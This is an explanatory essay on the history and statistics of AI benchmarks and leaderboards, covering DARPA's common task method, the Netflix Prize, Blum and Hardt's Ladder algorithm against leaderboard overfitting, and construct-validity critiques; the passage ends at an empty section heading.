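# Benchmarking as Competition in AI Research: How Leaderboards Shape What Counts as Progress and Whose Standards Prevail

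## How AI research came to be run as a set of contests

Benchmarking is the usual way of comparing AI systems. Researchers give several systems the same tasks, score the answers by the same rule and publish the scores in a ranked table. The practice is older than most of the field's current methods, and experts disagree about what it achieves. Some credit competition with turning machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, into a field where one result builds on another. Others doubt that a winning score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. Still others argue that the contests favour the people who write the tests.

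### Scores, tables and records

A benchmark is a set of test tasks and a scoring rule that a community uses to compare systems. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with known answers (the test set), and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Model A answers 900 correctly and scores 90.0%, while model B answers 906 correctly and scores 90.6%. A leaderboard, the public table that ranks systems by score, puts B above A. If 90.6% is the best score anyone has reported on that benchmark, it is also called the state of the art. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a new algorithm is now justified largely by beating the state of the art. They call this the "iron rule", a phrase they borrow from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt.

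B leads by six questions. Every score contains some luck, because another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. For a proportion p on n questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.95 percentage points, so B's 0.6-point lead is smaller than the standard error of either score. Because both models answered the same questions, they can be compared more precisely by looking only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The leaderboard would show the same order and the same gap whether B alone was right on 33 questions and A alone on 27, or B alone was right on six and A alone on none. Sixty tosses of a fair coin might well produce the first split, but luck is a much weaker explanation for the second.

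The score also loses its meaning if the models have seen the questions before. Organisers therefore use a held-out test set, which is kept out of training so that the score reflects performance on new cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that a benchmark measures the empirical error, which is a model's average error over the test items (10% for model A). This is used to estimate the expected error, which is the average the model would show over an endless supply of items from the same source. The estimate is fair if the test items are independent of the model, each item is an independent draw from a single population, and there are enough items. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. But none of these conditions connects a score on one kind of question to ability on another kind, which Freiesleben and Zezulka treat as a separate inference that needs its own evidence.

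Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Critics apply the law to benchmarks because everyone who competes on one is aiming at the score. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, acknowledges this criticism while defending benchmarks.

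*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes AI research as a sport, meaning a domain whose participants compete within a community, under standardised rules and objectives, "striving for recognition within a structured framework". Orr and Kang compare a shared dataset to a basketball court. The lines are in the same places in Toronto and New Orleans, so a win in one city is comparable to a win in the other, and a shared dataset likewise makes results comparable between research teams that never meet. They trace the sport through three episodes, each roughly two decades after the last: a set of handwritten characters that gave researchers a community, a government programme that gave them a standard procedure, and a commercial prize that gave them a public competition.

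### Highleyman's characters

In the late 1950s several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which method worked best. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner that recorded handwritten symbols on punch cards, and asked 50 people to write the 26 capital letters and the ten digits. This gave them 1,800 characters, each stored as a 12-by-12 grid of black or white cells.

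Highleyman and Kamentsky used their cards to check other people's results. In *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine* (1959), Bledsoe and Browning of the Sandia Corporation described a machine that viewed a character through 150 photocells, grouped at random into 75 pairs. During training, it stored every combination of light and dark that each pair showed for each letter. To read a new character, it counted how many of the 75 combinations it had already stored for each letter and chose the letter with the highest count. They reported that it recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated the method on their own cards, it recognised 19.6%.

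The original paper suggests that the gap reflects limited testing rather than a false claim. The 78.4% is an average over five random groupings of the photocells, which scored between 77.2% and 80.1%. Bledsoe and Browning therefore had good evidence that their result did not depend on a lucky grouping, but no such evidence that it would hold for other people's handwriting. New characters lowered the score by almost 59 points, compared with a spread of less than three points across the groupings.

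Bledsoe found the new figure surprisingly low and asked for the cards, which Highleyman mailed to Sandia. He trained the method on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the remaining 10. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, think this may be the first use of the train-test split, which is still used today and divides a dataset into one part for learning and a held-out part for scoring. After some tuning, Bledsoe got the error rate down to about 60%. The resulting accuracy of about 40% was roughly double what Highleyman and Kamentsky had found and half what the 1959 paper had reported. Bledsoe blamed the small dataset and guessed that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets.

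Once researchers shared the data, they could compare their results. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used Bledsoe's split of the data and reached an error rate of 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%, and also tested human readers, who misread 15.7% of the characters. The human error rate suggests that a good part of the remaining error came from the characters on the cards.

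In 1963, Highleyman offered copies of his data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. He called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and added that a formal one ought to be better thought out. Orr and Kang emphasize that the dataset became a standard for the field because it was available, and that its users lost sight of his warnings. They find that datasets still become standards informally. A team picks a dataset for convenience, its paper does well, and later teams have to report results on the same dataset to show an improvement.

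The mechanism is believable, but the link between Highleyman's data and later benchmarks is weaker than Orr and Kang suggest. Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies of the cards may have existed, and say that hardly anyone remembered them by the time benchmarks became common in the late 1980s. Highleyman's data look more like an early example of benchmarking than a cause of it.

### The common task method

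The stronger push came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In the 1960s it gave AI laboratories millions of dollars, often without asking for timetables or justifications, and researchers promised a great deal in return. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, set a group of students to build a substantial part of a visual system over one summer. Disappointment followed, and in 1969 John Pierce, a vice president of Bell Labs, wrote that people in speech recognition behaved "not like scientists, but like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". By the mid-1970s American funding for speech recognition and machine translation had dried up, and it did not return for about a decade.

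In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, found a way for funding to resume. He introduced what is called the common task method, or Common Task Framework, which organises research around a shared task, shared data, a fixed score and a neutral evaluator. DARPA chose a narrow task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, prepared the data and the tests. Laboratories could build whatever they liked from the training material. NIST then tested their systems on material outside the training set, and DARPA judged its programme by the results. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* dates NIST's test protocols and reference test sets for speech research to 1987.

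One of the first products was TIMIT, a speech dataset whose prototype went out on CD-ROM in December 1988. It held about five hours of speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, already divided into training and test sets. The speakers were mostly employees of Texas Instruments. Seventy per cent were men, and 578 of the 630 were white. Even if NIST treated all laboratories equally, its choice of recordings could favour systems that recognised some people's speech better than others'.

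Funders who distrusted AI liked the method because it required so little trust. An official who could not judge how a speech recogniser worked could still compare its error rate with last year's and show the trend to whoever controlled the budget. A laboratory could no longer make up for a poor system with a good demonstration. According to an abstract in the programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the scheme began as an attempt to guard against fraud. Hardt and Recht quote the computational linguist Kenneth Church, who called Wayne's programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". The phrase is a reply to Pierce, who had written that deceit and glamour were how one sold things to suckers.

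Few people welcomed DARPA's evaluations. Sceptics replied that no amount of measurement would turn water into gasoline, and researchers complained of being back in first grade, always told what to do and then tested on it. Researchers seem to have changed their minds because the evaluations were useful in their daily work. With a fixed way of scoring its system, a team can make a small change, see whether the score improves, and keep or drop the change, which engineers call hill climbing. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. In 1992 DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual series of workshops built on the same plan.

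Researchers outside the DARPA programmes took up the habit on their own. In 1987 David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online so that people could compare algorithms on the same data. The collection became so popular that by 1995 Lorenza Saitta was protesting, at a leading machine learning conference, that it let people publish dull papers about tiny improvements. A few years later Yann LeCun, who helped create a benchmark of handwritten digits named MNIST, kept an informal leaderboard for it on his personal web page. In February 1999 the error rates listed there ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear method to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks. The best methods now get about 99.87% of the digits right, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

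### The Netflix Prize

Unlike LeCun's page, the contest that Netflix announced in October 2006 had a prize and a deadline. Netflix was then a DVD rental service, and its engineers had run out of ways to improve Cinematch, the program that predicted how many stars a customer would give a film. The company offered $1 million to anyone who could make the predictions at least 10% more accurate, and released about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films.

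The score was the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and real ratings. Lower was better, and squaring the gaps made large misses count heavily. On the data that eventually decided the contest, Cinematch had an error of about 0.95 stars, which put the target at about 0.86.

Netflix also kept back some 2.8 million ratings for entrants to predict, and divided them at random into two halves. Scores on one half, the quiz set, appeared on the public leaderboard. Scores on the other half, the test set, stayed secret and would decide the winner. Netflix divided the ratings to guard against overfitting to the test, which means raising a score by adapting to a particular test set without improving on the wider task. A team that submits repeatedly learns a little about the quiz ratings from each score and can adjust its model to fit them, but it can't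 do this with a set whose scores it never sees.

More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part in the Netflix Prize. On 26 June 2009 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, an alliance of four former rival teams, submitted predictions 10.05% better than Cinematch's. Passing 10% gave the other teams 30 days to respond, as Ortutay (2009) reported in *Group comes close to winning $1M Netflix prize*, so Orr and Kang are wrong to treat this submission as the moment of victory. Many of the remaining teams used the month to combine as The Ensemble. According to KDnuggets (2009), a data-mining newsletter, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos drew level with The Ensemble at 10.09% in the last half hour of the contest. Twenty minutes later, with four minutes left, The Ensemble posted 10.10%.

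The Ensemble finished first on the public leaderboard but lost the contest. On the secret test set, it and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos both had an error of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. The rules compared errors to four decimal places and awarded a tie to the earlier submission, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which had submitted 20 minutes before The Ensemble, won the million dollars.

Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reports Netflix's estimate that the winning system's 10.06% gain in accuracy meant twice as much customer satisfaction. Yet Netflix never put the system into service. It consisted of 104 algorithms, with a neural network to merge their outputs, and Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained on Netflix's technology blog in 2012 that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of running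 it. Netflix's business had also changed. It launched its streaming service in 2007, and by the end of the contest it could see what customers played, paused and abandoned. Predicting what would keep them watching had become more valuable than predicting their star ratings.

Orr and Kang take the episode as a warning that a leaderboard can accurately track progress towards a goal even when that progress has little practical use. That seems right, though the two causes call for different remedies. Netflix could have penalised complexity in its rules, and a simpler system would probably have won. But no rule written in 2006 would have kept star ratings important after streaming arrived, and a private research project with the same target would have become just as outdated.

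### From ImageNet to the launch post

Contests of this form soon became routine. In December 2023, Orr and Kang counted more than 600 hosted on Kaggle, a platform owned by Google. One of them, on telling students' essays from machine-written ones, had drawn 2,516 teams. Like the Netflix contest, Kaggle uses one hidden dataset to rank teams during the contest and another to determine the final result.

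The academic contest ImageNet did the most for the format's reputation. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its organisers held a yearly competition on part of it between 2010 and 2017. In the best-known event, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton beat every other entry by a wide margin. Hardt and Recht credit that result with helping to start the present enthusiasm for deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which appeared in 2018, played the same role for language. It combines several tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Both benchmarks were presented more ambitiously than Highleyman's standard, which he had apologised for as temporary. ImageNet's makers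 spoke of mapping "the entire world of objects", and GLUE was named for general language understanding.

Companies have since used these scores in their marketing. When Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the state of the art on 30. It highlighted MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, on which it reported the first score above human performance. Orr and Kang regard such announcements largely as publicity, and point out that exams designed for people make a machine look more capable than the score alone warrants. Companies still launch new models with posts that compare their scores with those of rivals, and commercial leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, continue to rank the models after release.

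A launch post differs from one of Wayne's evaluations in who controls the test. DARPA's laboratories worked from shared data and NIST did the scoring. A company that launches a model has usually trained it on data of its own choosing, run many of the tests itself and decided which results to publish. Even an outside examiner has a harder job than NIST had, because current models are trained on huge, barely sorted collections of web pages. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains that the person running a test neither knows nor controls what data a model was trained on, and that a model trained on material similar to the test gains an advantage that its ranking does not reveal.

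## The case that competition makes research cumulative

Research is cumulative when one team can check another team's result and improve on it. Some defenders of benchmarks argue that the arrangement Wayne set up at DARPA made this possible, because researchers who shared data, tests and scores could keep each small improvement and build the next one on it. Earlier researchers on speech and language, they say, had failed to do this. These defenders regret as much as the critics do that companies have weakened the arrangement by testing their own models.

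### From experience to experiment

John Pierce, whose 1969 letter helped end American funding for speech recognition, complained that the field never built on its earlier work. He said researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," Pierce wrote. He wanted engineers to wait until scientists understood speech and language better.

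In *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech recognition research from 1972, Mark Liberman argues that Jelinek found a way to run experiments without waiting for a good theory of language. His group compared algorithms on fixed training and test material, using a score that a computer could calculate. Each change to the system became an experiment because it either lowered the error rate or did not. When Wayne took up the idea in 1986, the competition between algorithms became a competition between research groups too.

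Liberman credits Wayne's version with practical advantages. Newcomers could join easily because they received a defined task and the data for it. Researchers came to share goals and assumptions. Visible progress kept funding steady for decades before anyone had a product that sold. Over that time, many small improvements to algorithms added up until speech recognition and machine translation were usable in many applications, without any major breakthrough. Liberman wrote this two years before a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, so his argument does not depend on the success of deep learning.

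Shared tests also changed how researchers settled arguments. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to give high marks to papers from their own school of thought and low marks to the rest. Few papers had a section evaluating their results in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later. Church was himself a convert to probabilistic methods. Liberman remembers that Church, as a student at MIT in the late 1970s, resisted the suggestion that he add probabilities to his grammar and quoted a professor who thought that anyone who needed to count higher than one had made a mistake. With a shared test, researchers who used probabilities could show lower error rates to colleagues who disliked their approach.

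Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, argues that no other sort of programme could have won American funding in the mid-1980s. He has since become less enthusiastic. Church and Hestness worry that the field may have replaced empty debates with mindless metrics, and Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, a later article in the same series, warn that chasing state-of-the-art numbers displaces collaboration between disciplines.

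### Donoho's three ingredients

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, considers contests essential but not sufficient. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) attributes the recent rapid progress in machine learning to the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. He calls it "frictionless reproducibility" when researchers can get all three online. A researcher who hears of a new result can then rerun the experiment within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves.

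Donoho explains what goes wrong when shared data, shared code or a contest is missing. In much clinical research, only a few accredited people may see the patients' records, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The Netflix Prize had shared data and a leaderboard but no general sharing of code, so competitors could see who was ahead but couldn't build on the leader's program. Researchers who share data and code without a contest can reproduce one another's work but have no agreed problem to work on. A contest gives them a defined task and a single number to improve, and the number gives strangers a reason to rerun each other's experiments.

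The arrangement also keeps a paper's claims narrow. An author reports that a program achieved a certain score on a particular public dataset, and anyone who doubts it can run the program. Donoho calls such a literature simply true, which is right in the limited sense that the program did produce the score.

He had expected data and code sharing to mature for decades, but the importance of contests surprised him, and he accepted it somewhat reluctantly. He also warns that when scores are close, the winning method may be a set of random tweaks that happened to suit the test. Other researchers can find this out only by examining the code, which they can't do unless it is shared.

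### Rankings rather than scores

Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the most guarded defence of them. He grants that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases, depend on annotators who receive little of the profit, and favour large companies. He still holds that they worked, which puzzles him because machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet and tested against it for years, although statisticians recommend keeping such data locked away. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks.

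Hardt observes that a model's accuracy often changed a good deal from one dataset to another, even when the datasets were similar, but models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image datasets too. He therefore regards rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Rankings are easier to get right than scores. If the questions are unusually hard, every model's score will drop, but the best model may still come first. Hardt is less confident about rankings of current language models, because outsiders can't control their training data.

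### What a held-out test guarantees

There is a mathematical reason to expect a test to pick out good models, provided that nobody has adapted to it. Suppose that 1,000 teams each submit one model without having learned anything about the test items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far luck can separate a model's score on n test items from its true accuracy, which is 100% minus its expected error. For a single model, the chance that they differ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For k models, the chance that at least one differs by more than ε is at most k times as large:

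2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives the margin of error. With probability at least 1 − d, every one of the k scores lies within

√( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

of the model's true accuracy. With 10,000 items, 1,000 models and d = 0.05, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points. It would be 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 points for a million. The margin grows so slowly because the number of models enters only through its logarithm, and that is why one test set can serve a very large contest.

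The margin also limits how far the winner can fall short of the best model entered. In the worst case, the winner's true accuracy is 2.3 points below its score and the best model's is 2.3 points above its own, so the winner is at most 4.6 points worse. Actual errors are usually smaller, because the formula allows for the worst case and competing models tend to fail on many of the same items. Even so, the guarantee supports the defenders' case much better for large jumps in performance than for entries separated by a few tenths of a point.

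### When entrants learn from their scores

The calculation assumes that the organiser could have collected all the models before drawing the test items. A team that adjusts its model after seeing its score breaks this assumption.

Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how much this can matter, using an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the test consists of 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers, each of which gets about half the questions right, give or take 0.8 percentage points. The attacker then throws away the lists that scored below half and answers each question with the majority vote of the rest. Every remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these advantages.

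A normal approximation puts the final list's score at about 61%. On new questions it would still be right half the time, so the score overstates its accuracy by about 11 points. The formula for fixed models gives a margin of only 3.6 points for this many entries and questions. That margin holds for the 1,000 random lists, because the attacker could have written them in advance, but not for the final list, which the attacker built using their scores. In general, the error from this attack grows with √(k/n), while the margin for fixed models grows with √((ln k)/n). An attacker with about as many attempts as there are questions can make the public score almost meaningless.

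Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. Under Kaggle's usual rules, the final entry scored far better than chance on the public leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers. The attacker doesn't need to know which answers count towards the public score. Kaggle limits how often teams may submit and rounds the scores, but it rounded them to five decimal places, which is much too precise to hide the information the attacker needs. A second, secret test set protects the final ranking, as it did in the Netflix Prize, but not the public leaderboard. Researchers who compete on a benchmark whose answers are online have no second set.

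### The Ladder

Earlier work had shown that no efficient method can keep accurate scores for an unlimited series of entries that adapt to one another. Blum and Hardt get round this by asking for less. A leaderboard does not have to report an accurate score for every entry, as long as it reports the best one so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and starts each team without a record.
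2. A team submits its predictions, and the organiser works out their error rate on the hidden answers without revealing it.
3. If the new error rate is below the team's record by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, and the rounded figure becomes the team's new public record.
4. Otherwise the organiser shows the team its old record again.

With a step size of one percentage point, a team's first five entries might go like this:

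| Entry | Error rate on hidden answers | Record before entry | Figure the team sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | none | 20% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | 20% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.6% | 19% | 18% |

The second and fourth entries were slightly better than anything the team had submitted before, but the team can't tell, so it can't add up small, lucky gains.

The protection works because a team can learn little from the leaderboard. Each new record lowers the figure by at least one step, so with steps of one point a team can set only about 100 records, however often it submits. All its other entries return a number it already had. The timing and values of the records therefore contain everything the team has learned from the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories of records, which limits how many different models any strategy could produce.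 They then apply the formula for fixed models to all of those models at once.

A larger step gives away less information but makes the table coarser. Balancing the two leads to the error bound. With high probability, the gap between the figure on the leaderboard and the true error rate of the best entry so far never exceeds a constant times

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

where k is the number of entries and n the number of test items. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log k/n), even when teams fix their models in advance.

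The number of entries again affects the bound only through a logarithm, but the guaranteed error is still large. With 10,000 items and 1,000 entries, the explicit form of the theorem guarantees accuracy only to within about 16 points at 95% probability, even with the best choice of step. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes roughly eight times as much data. The guarantee is loose because it has to hold against every conceivable strategy, and an organiser can't use it to judge whether a one-point lead is real.

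For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version without a preset step. A new entry must beat the old record by more than one standard error of the difference between them, which the organiser calculates item by item. This version kept the score close to the truth in their simulated attack, even after they adapted the attack to it. When they replayed 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, the Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten. That contest had seen little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm in such a contest, but not how well it would protect one where overfitting was a serious problem. Some of the places also meant little, since after correcting for the number of comparisons, Blum and Hardt could distinguish only the eighth and ninth entries from the leader.

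The Ladder keeps a separate record for each team, so an entrant can cheat by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable, but calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. If an entrant had ten accounts, the organiser would need about ten times as much data for the same accuracy.

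Blum and Hardt suggest that their algorithm, the Ladder, may also explain why researchers overfit less in practice than they could. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rules. This plausibly answers part of Hardt's puzzle, but it depends on researchers restraining themselves, because nobody enforces those rules when the test answers are public.

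### Public leaderboards and effort

Even an accurate leaderboard may be bad for a contest, because competitors who see that they are far behind may give up. Those who see that they are close may work harder, and economic theory does not settle which effect is larger. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) compared contests with and without a public leaderboard, using past contests and an experiment.

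The study began with the records of 57 Kaggle contests, which drew an average of 894 teams and offered an average prize of about $30,500. Public and final scores had a correlation of 0.99, yet the team at the top of the public table won only 29 of the 57 contests, and one winner had ranked 54th there.

Since all 57 contests had a public leaderboard, Lemus and Marshall needed a model to estimate what would have happened without one. In their model, players of higher or lower ability join a contest at random times. After each entry, a player decides whether the improved chance of winning is worth the effort of preparing another, and if not, quits for good. Lemus and Marshall estimated this effort and the players' abilities separately for each contest, then worked out how the same players would behave if they could see their own scores but not their rivals'. On average, the public leaderboard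 raised the number of entries by 21% and the best score by 1.7%, though it lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests.

Most of the extra entries came from the stronger players. Similarly, in the Kaggle records, when somebody raised the top score substantially, the number of entries fell by about 2% overall, but teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted more. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) found that in 755 programming contests that assigned competitors at random, most people performed worse when they faced more rivals, while the most skilled performed better. A contest sponsor who wants one excellent solution may gladly accept this, but it is harder to reconcile with Liberman's picture of a method that brings more people into a field.

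For the experiment, Lemus and Marshall recruited 220 students at the University of Illinois and randomly divided them into 44 contests of five. Half the contests, also chosen at random, had a public leaderboard. The students had ten days to predict the missing values of a mathematical function, and the winner of each contest received a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard averaged about 39 entries, compared with about 8 in the others, and their average best score was 0.22, compared with 0.16. Similar numbers of students took part in both groups, so the leaderboard seems to have made participants submit entries more often.

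The experiment is good evidence that feedback raised effort, but less clear evidence that rivalry did. Lemus and Marshall write that the contests without a leaderboard gave players no feedback. If players could not see their own scores either, they could not check whether a change had helped, which may explain some of the difference. The model does separate a player's own score from rivals' scores, and its estimated effect is much smaller.

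Neither part of the study tests whether competition makes research cumulative. The model treats each entry as a separate draw from a player's range of possible scores and leaves out learning, so the best score rises mainly because strong players draw more often. It also estimates that in most of the contests the entries together cost more than the prize, so a sponsor may get a bargain while the competitors collectively lose money. The usual format, which awards prizes only for the final ranking, may not be the best one. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) finds that prizes that depend on how a contest unfolds can produce better results.

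### The objection from hindsight

Hardt concedes that people noticed the success of benchmarks afterwards and had no good reason to predict it. Machine learning advanced while researchers competed on benchmarks, but it also gained money and computing power in the same years, and any of the three might have produced the progress.

The effects of funding are especially hard to separate from those of competition. Wayne's evaluations were the condition for renewed funding of speech research, so the contests and the money arrived together. Defenders of competition can fairly say that the contests deserve credit for the money they attracted. But if attracting money was their main contribution, anything else that satisfied DARPA's sceptics might have worked as well.

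Donoho considers a rival explanation based on computing power, which he calls "brutal scaling". In this view, AI improves because companies train ever larger models on ever more data. He accepts that scaling worked over the previous decade, but notes that enormous increases in size produced small gains in accuracy, and he doubts that companies can afford to multiply training costs by another hundred or thousand. Even if he is right about future costs, scaling could still account for much of the progress already made.

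Donoho also argues that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, the same contests would have improved some other method until it produced many of the same advances. He notes that researchers later found simpler designs that could have matched the winning ImageNet entry of 2012, and that earlier contests on faces, fingerprints, voices and text had repeatedly brought poor systems up to human level without deep learning. The earlier contests are the better evidence, and they are consistent with Liberman's account of speech recognition. Donoho's claim about what would have happened without deep learning is weaker, because he assumes that the alternative method would have received the same billions of dollars. Even if another method could have replaced deep learning, that would not show that the contests were necessary.

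Two of Donoho's examples of rapid progress did not involve a contest. One is Seurat, a software package for analysing the genes active in single cells, which spread through its field within months because it was easy to use and drew attractive plots. The other is the development of Covid-19 vaccines, which he credits partly to the quick release of the virus's genetic sequence and to shared programs for analysing it. Both examples support his case for sharing data and code, but not his view that competition is also needed.

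Protein structure prediction comes closer to showing that competition makes research cumulative. Researchers have competed regularly since 1994 to predict protein shapes, and Donoho describes decades of gradual improvement under open rules. The best-known leap came when the AI company DeepMind entered with new methods and, in Donoho's words, "overwhelming computational resources". The contest made the leap visible and gave DeepMind a well-defined target. It is difficult to say how much of the leap the contest caused, since a company with that much computing power might have worked on the problem anyway.

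Researchers can organise contests more easily in fields where answers are simple to score, and those fields may progress faster for the same reason. A fair comparison between fields would also have to correct for this, and Donoho offers none that does. The randomised experiments avoid the problem, but they measure days of effort by individual competitors rather than decades of work by a field.

The history of speech recognition supports the defenders' case for shared measurement more firmly than their case for rivalry. From 1972, Jelinek's group at IBM compared its own algorithms on fixed data with a fixed score, more than a decade before DARPA made laboratories compete. By Liberman's account, this was already enough to turn speech recognition into an experimental subject. Wayne's contests then spread the practice to other laboratories and gave them a reason to keep it up. A field might still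 keep much of the benefit with less emphasis on who comes first.

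## The case that a winning score does not measure the ability it names

Jelinek's group could trust its error rate because it wanted a computer to transcribe speech, and the error rate counted transcription mistakes. Benchmarks of reasoning or language understanding are harder to trust because nobody can observe these abilities directly. Researchers instead write questions that they think require the ability and count the right answers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Critics argue that many popular benchmarks have little construct validity, or that nobody has checked whether they have it. If they are right, a model can win a fair and accurately scored contest without being the best at the ability the benchmark is named for.

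### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but when Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outdoors. The paper argues that no dataset can stand for vision or language in general, because every dataset is finite and was made in a particular place for a particular purpose, and adding more data would not change that.

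A benchmark's finite size is a weak objection on its own. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions, because the pollster knows who the voters are and can draw from them at random. The stronger objection is that the makers of general benchmarks did nothing comparable. GLUE's makers gathered 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing trouble or awkward formats. Fewer than ten tasks remained, each using a single sentence or a pair of sentences. They did not cover what speakers imply without saying, and they mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. ImageNet took its categories from an English word database. In its 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

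Companies have nevertheless drawn large conclusions from such tests. In 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues support benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, which is what DARPA's method was designed for. A defender of GLUE could therefore answer much of their criticism by renaming it "a few tasks on English sentences". Few people would celebrate a milestone on a benchmark with that name, so the question is whether anyone can justify calling it a test of general language understanding.

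### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka think researchers can sometimes draw conclusions about models from their benchmark scores, provided they state what else has to be true. They write the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the added assumptions and I for the conclusion. A bolder conclusion needs more assumptions, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

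They apply this to ImageNet, where the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Suppose a researcher concludes that these figures show how often models misclassify images in general. That takes three steps:

1. Generalisation: models make about as many errors on new pictures collected in the same way as the test pictures.
2. Extrapolation: they also do so on other collections of pictures and under other scoring rules.
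3. Conceptualisation: the benchmark captures what people mean by classifying images.

ImageNet has enough test pictures for the first step, but researchers had reused them for years. When another team rebuilt the test set by following the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse. That team attributed the drop to small differences in how it had collected the pictures rather than to overfitting, because newer models lost less than older ones. This explanation supports the first step but weakens the second. If such small differences can change the score so much, the score is a poor guide to the error rate on a different collection.

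ImageNet accepts only one label for each picture, although by one estimate about a fifth of the pictures have more than one plausible label. To compensate, the organisers let each model make five guesses and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched. A model shown a miniature schnauzer could therefore get full marks by naming the breed and adding four unrelated labels, such as "tiger" and "shovel". Another model could get no marks for five reasonable guesses that included similar breeds and objects near the dog. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the scores do not support claims about error rates in general, but do support the more modest claim that some models are better than others.

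The same method can stop researchers from reading too much into low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, entrants made 160 submissions predicting how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using surveys of their families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. When researchers interviewed 40 of the families, they found recording errors and influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong network of support outside her immediate family. Some of the failure was therefore due to the survey rather than to the unpredictability of lives.

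### Defining mathematical ability

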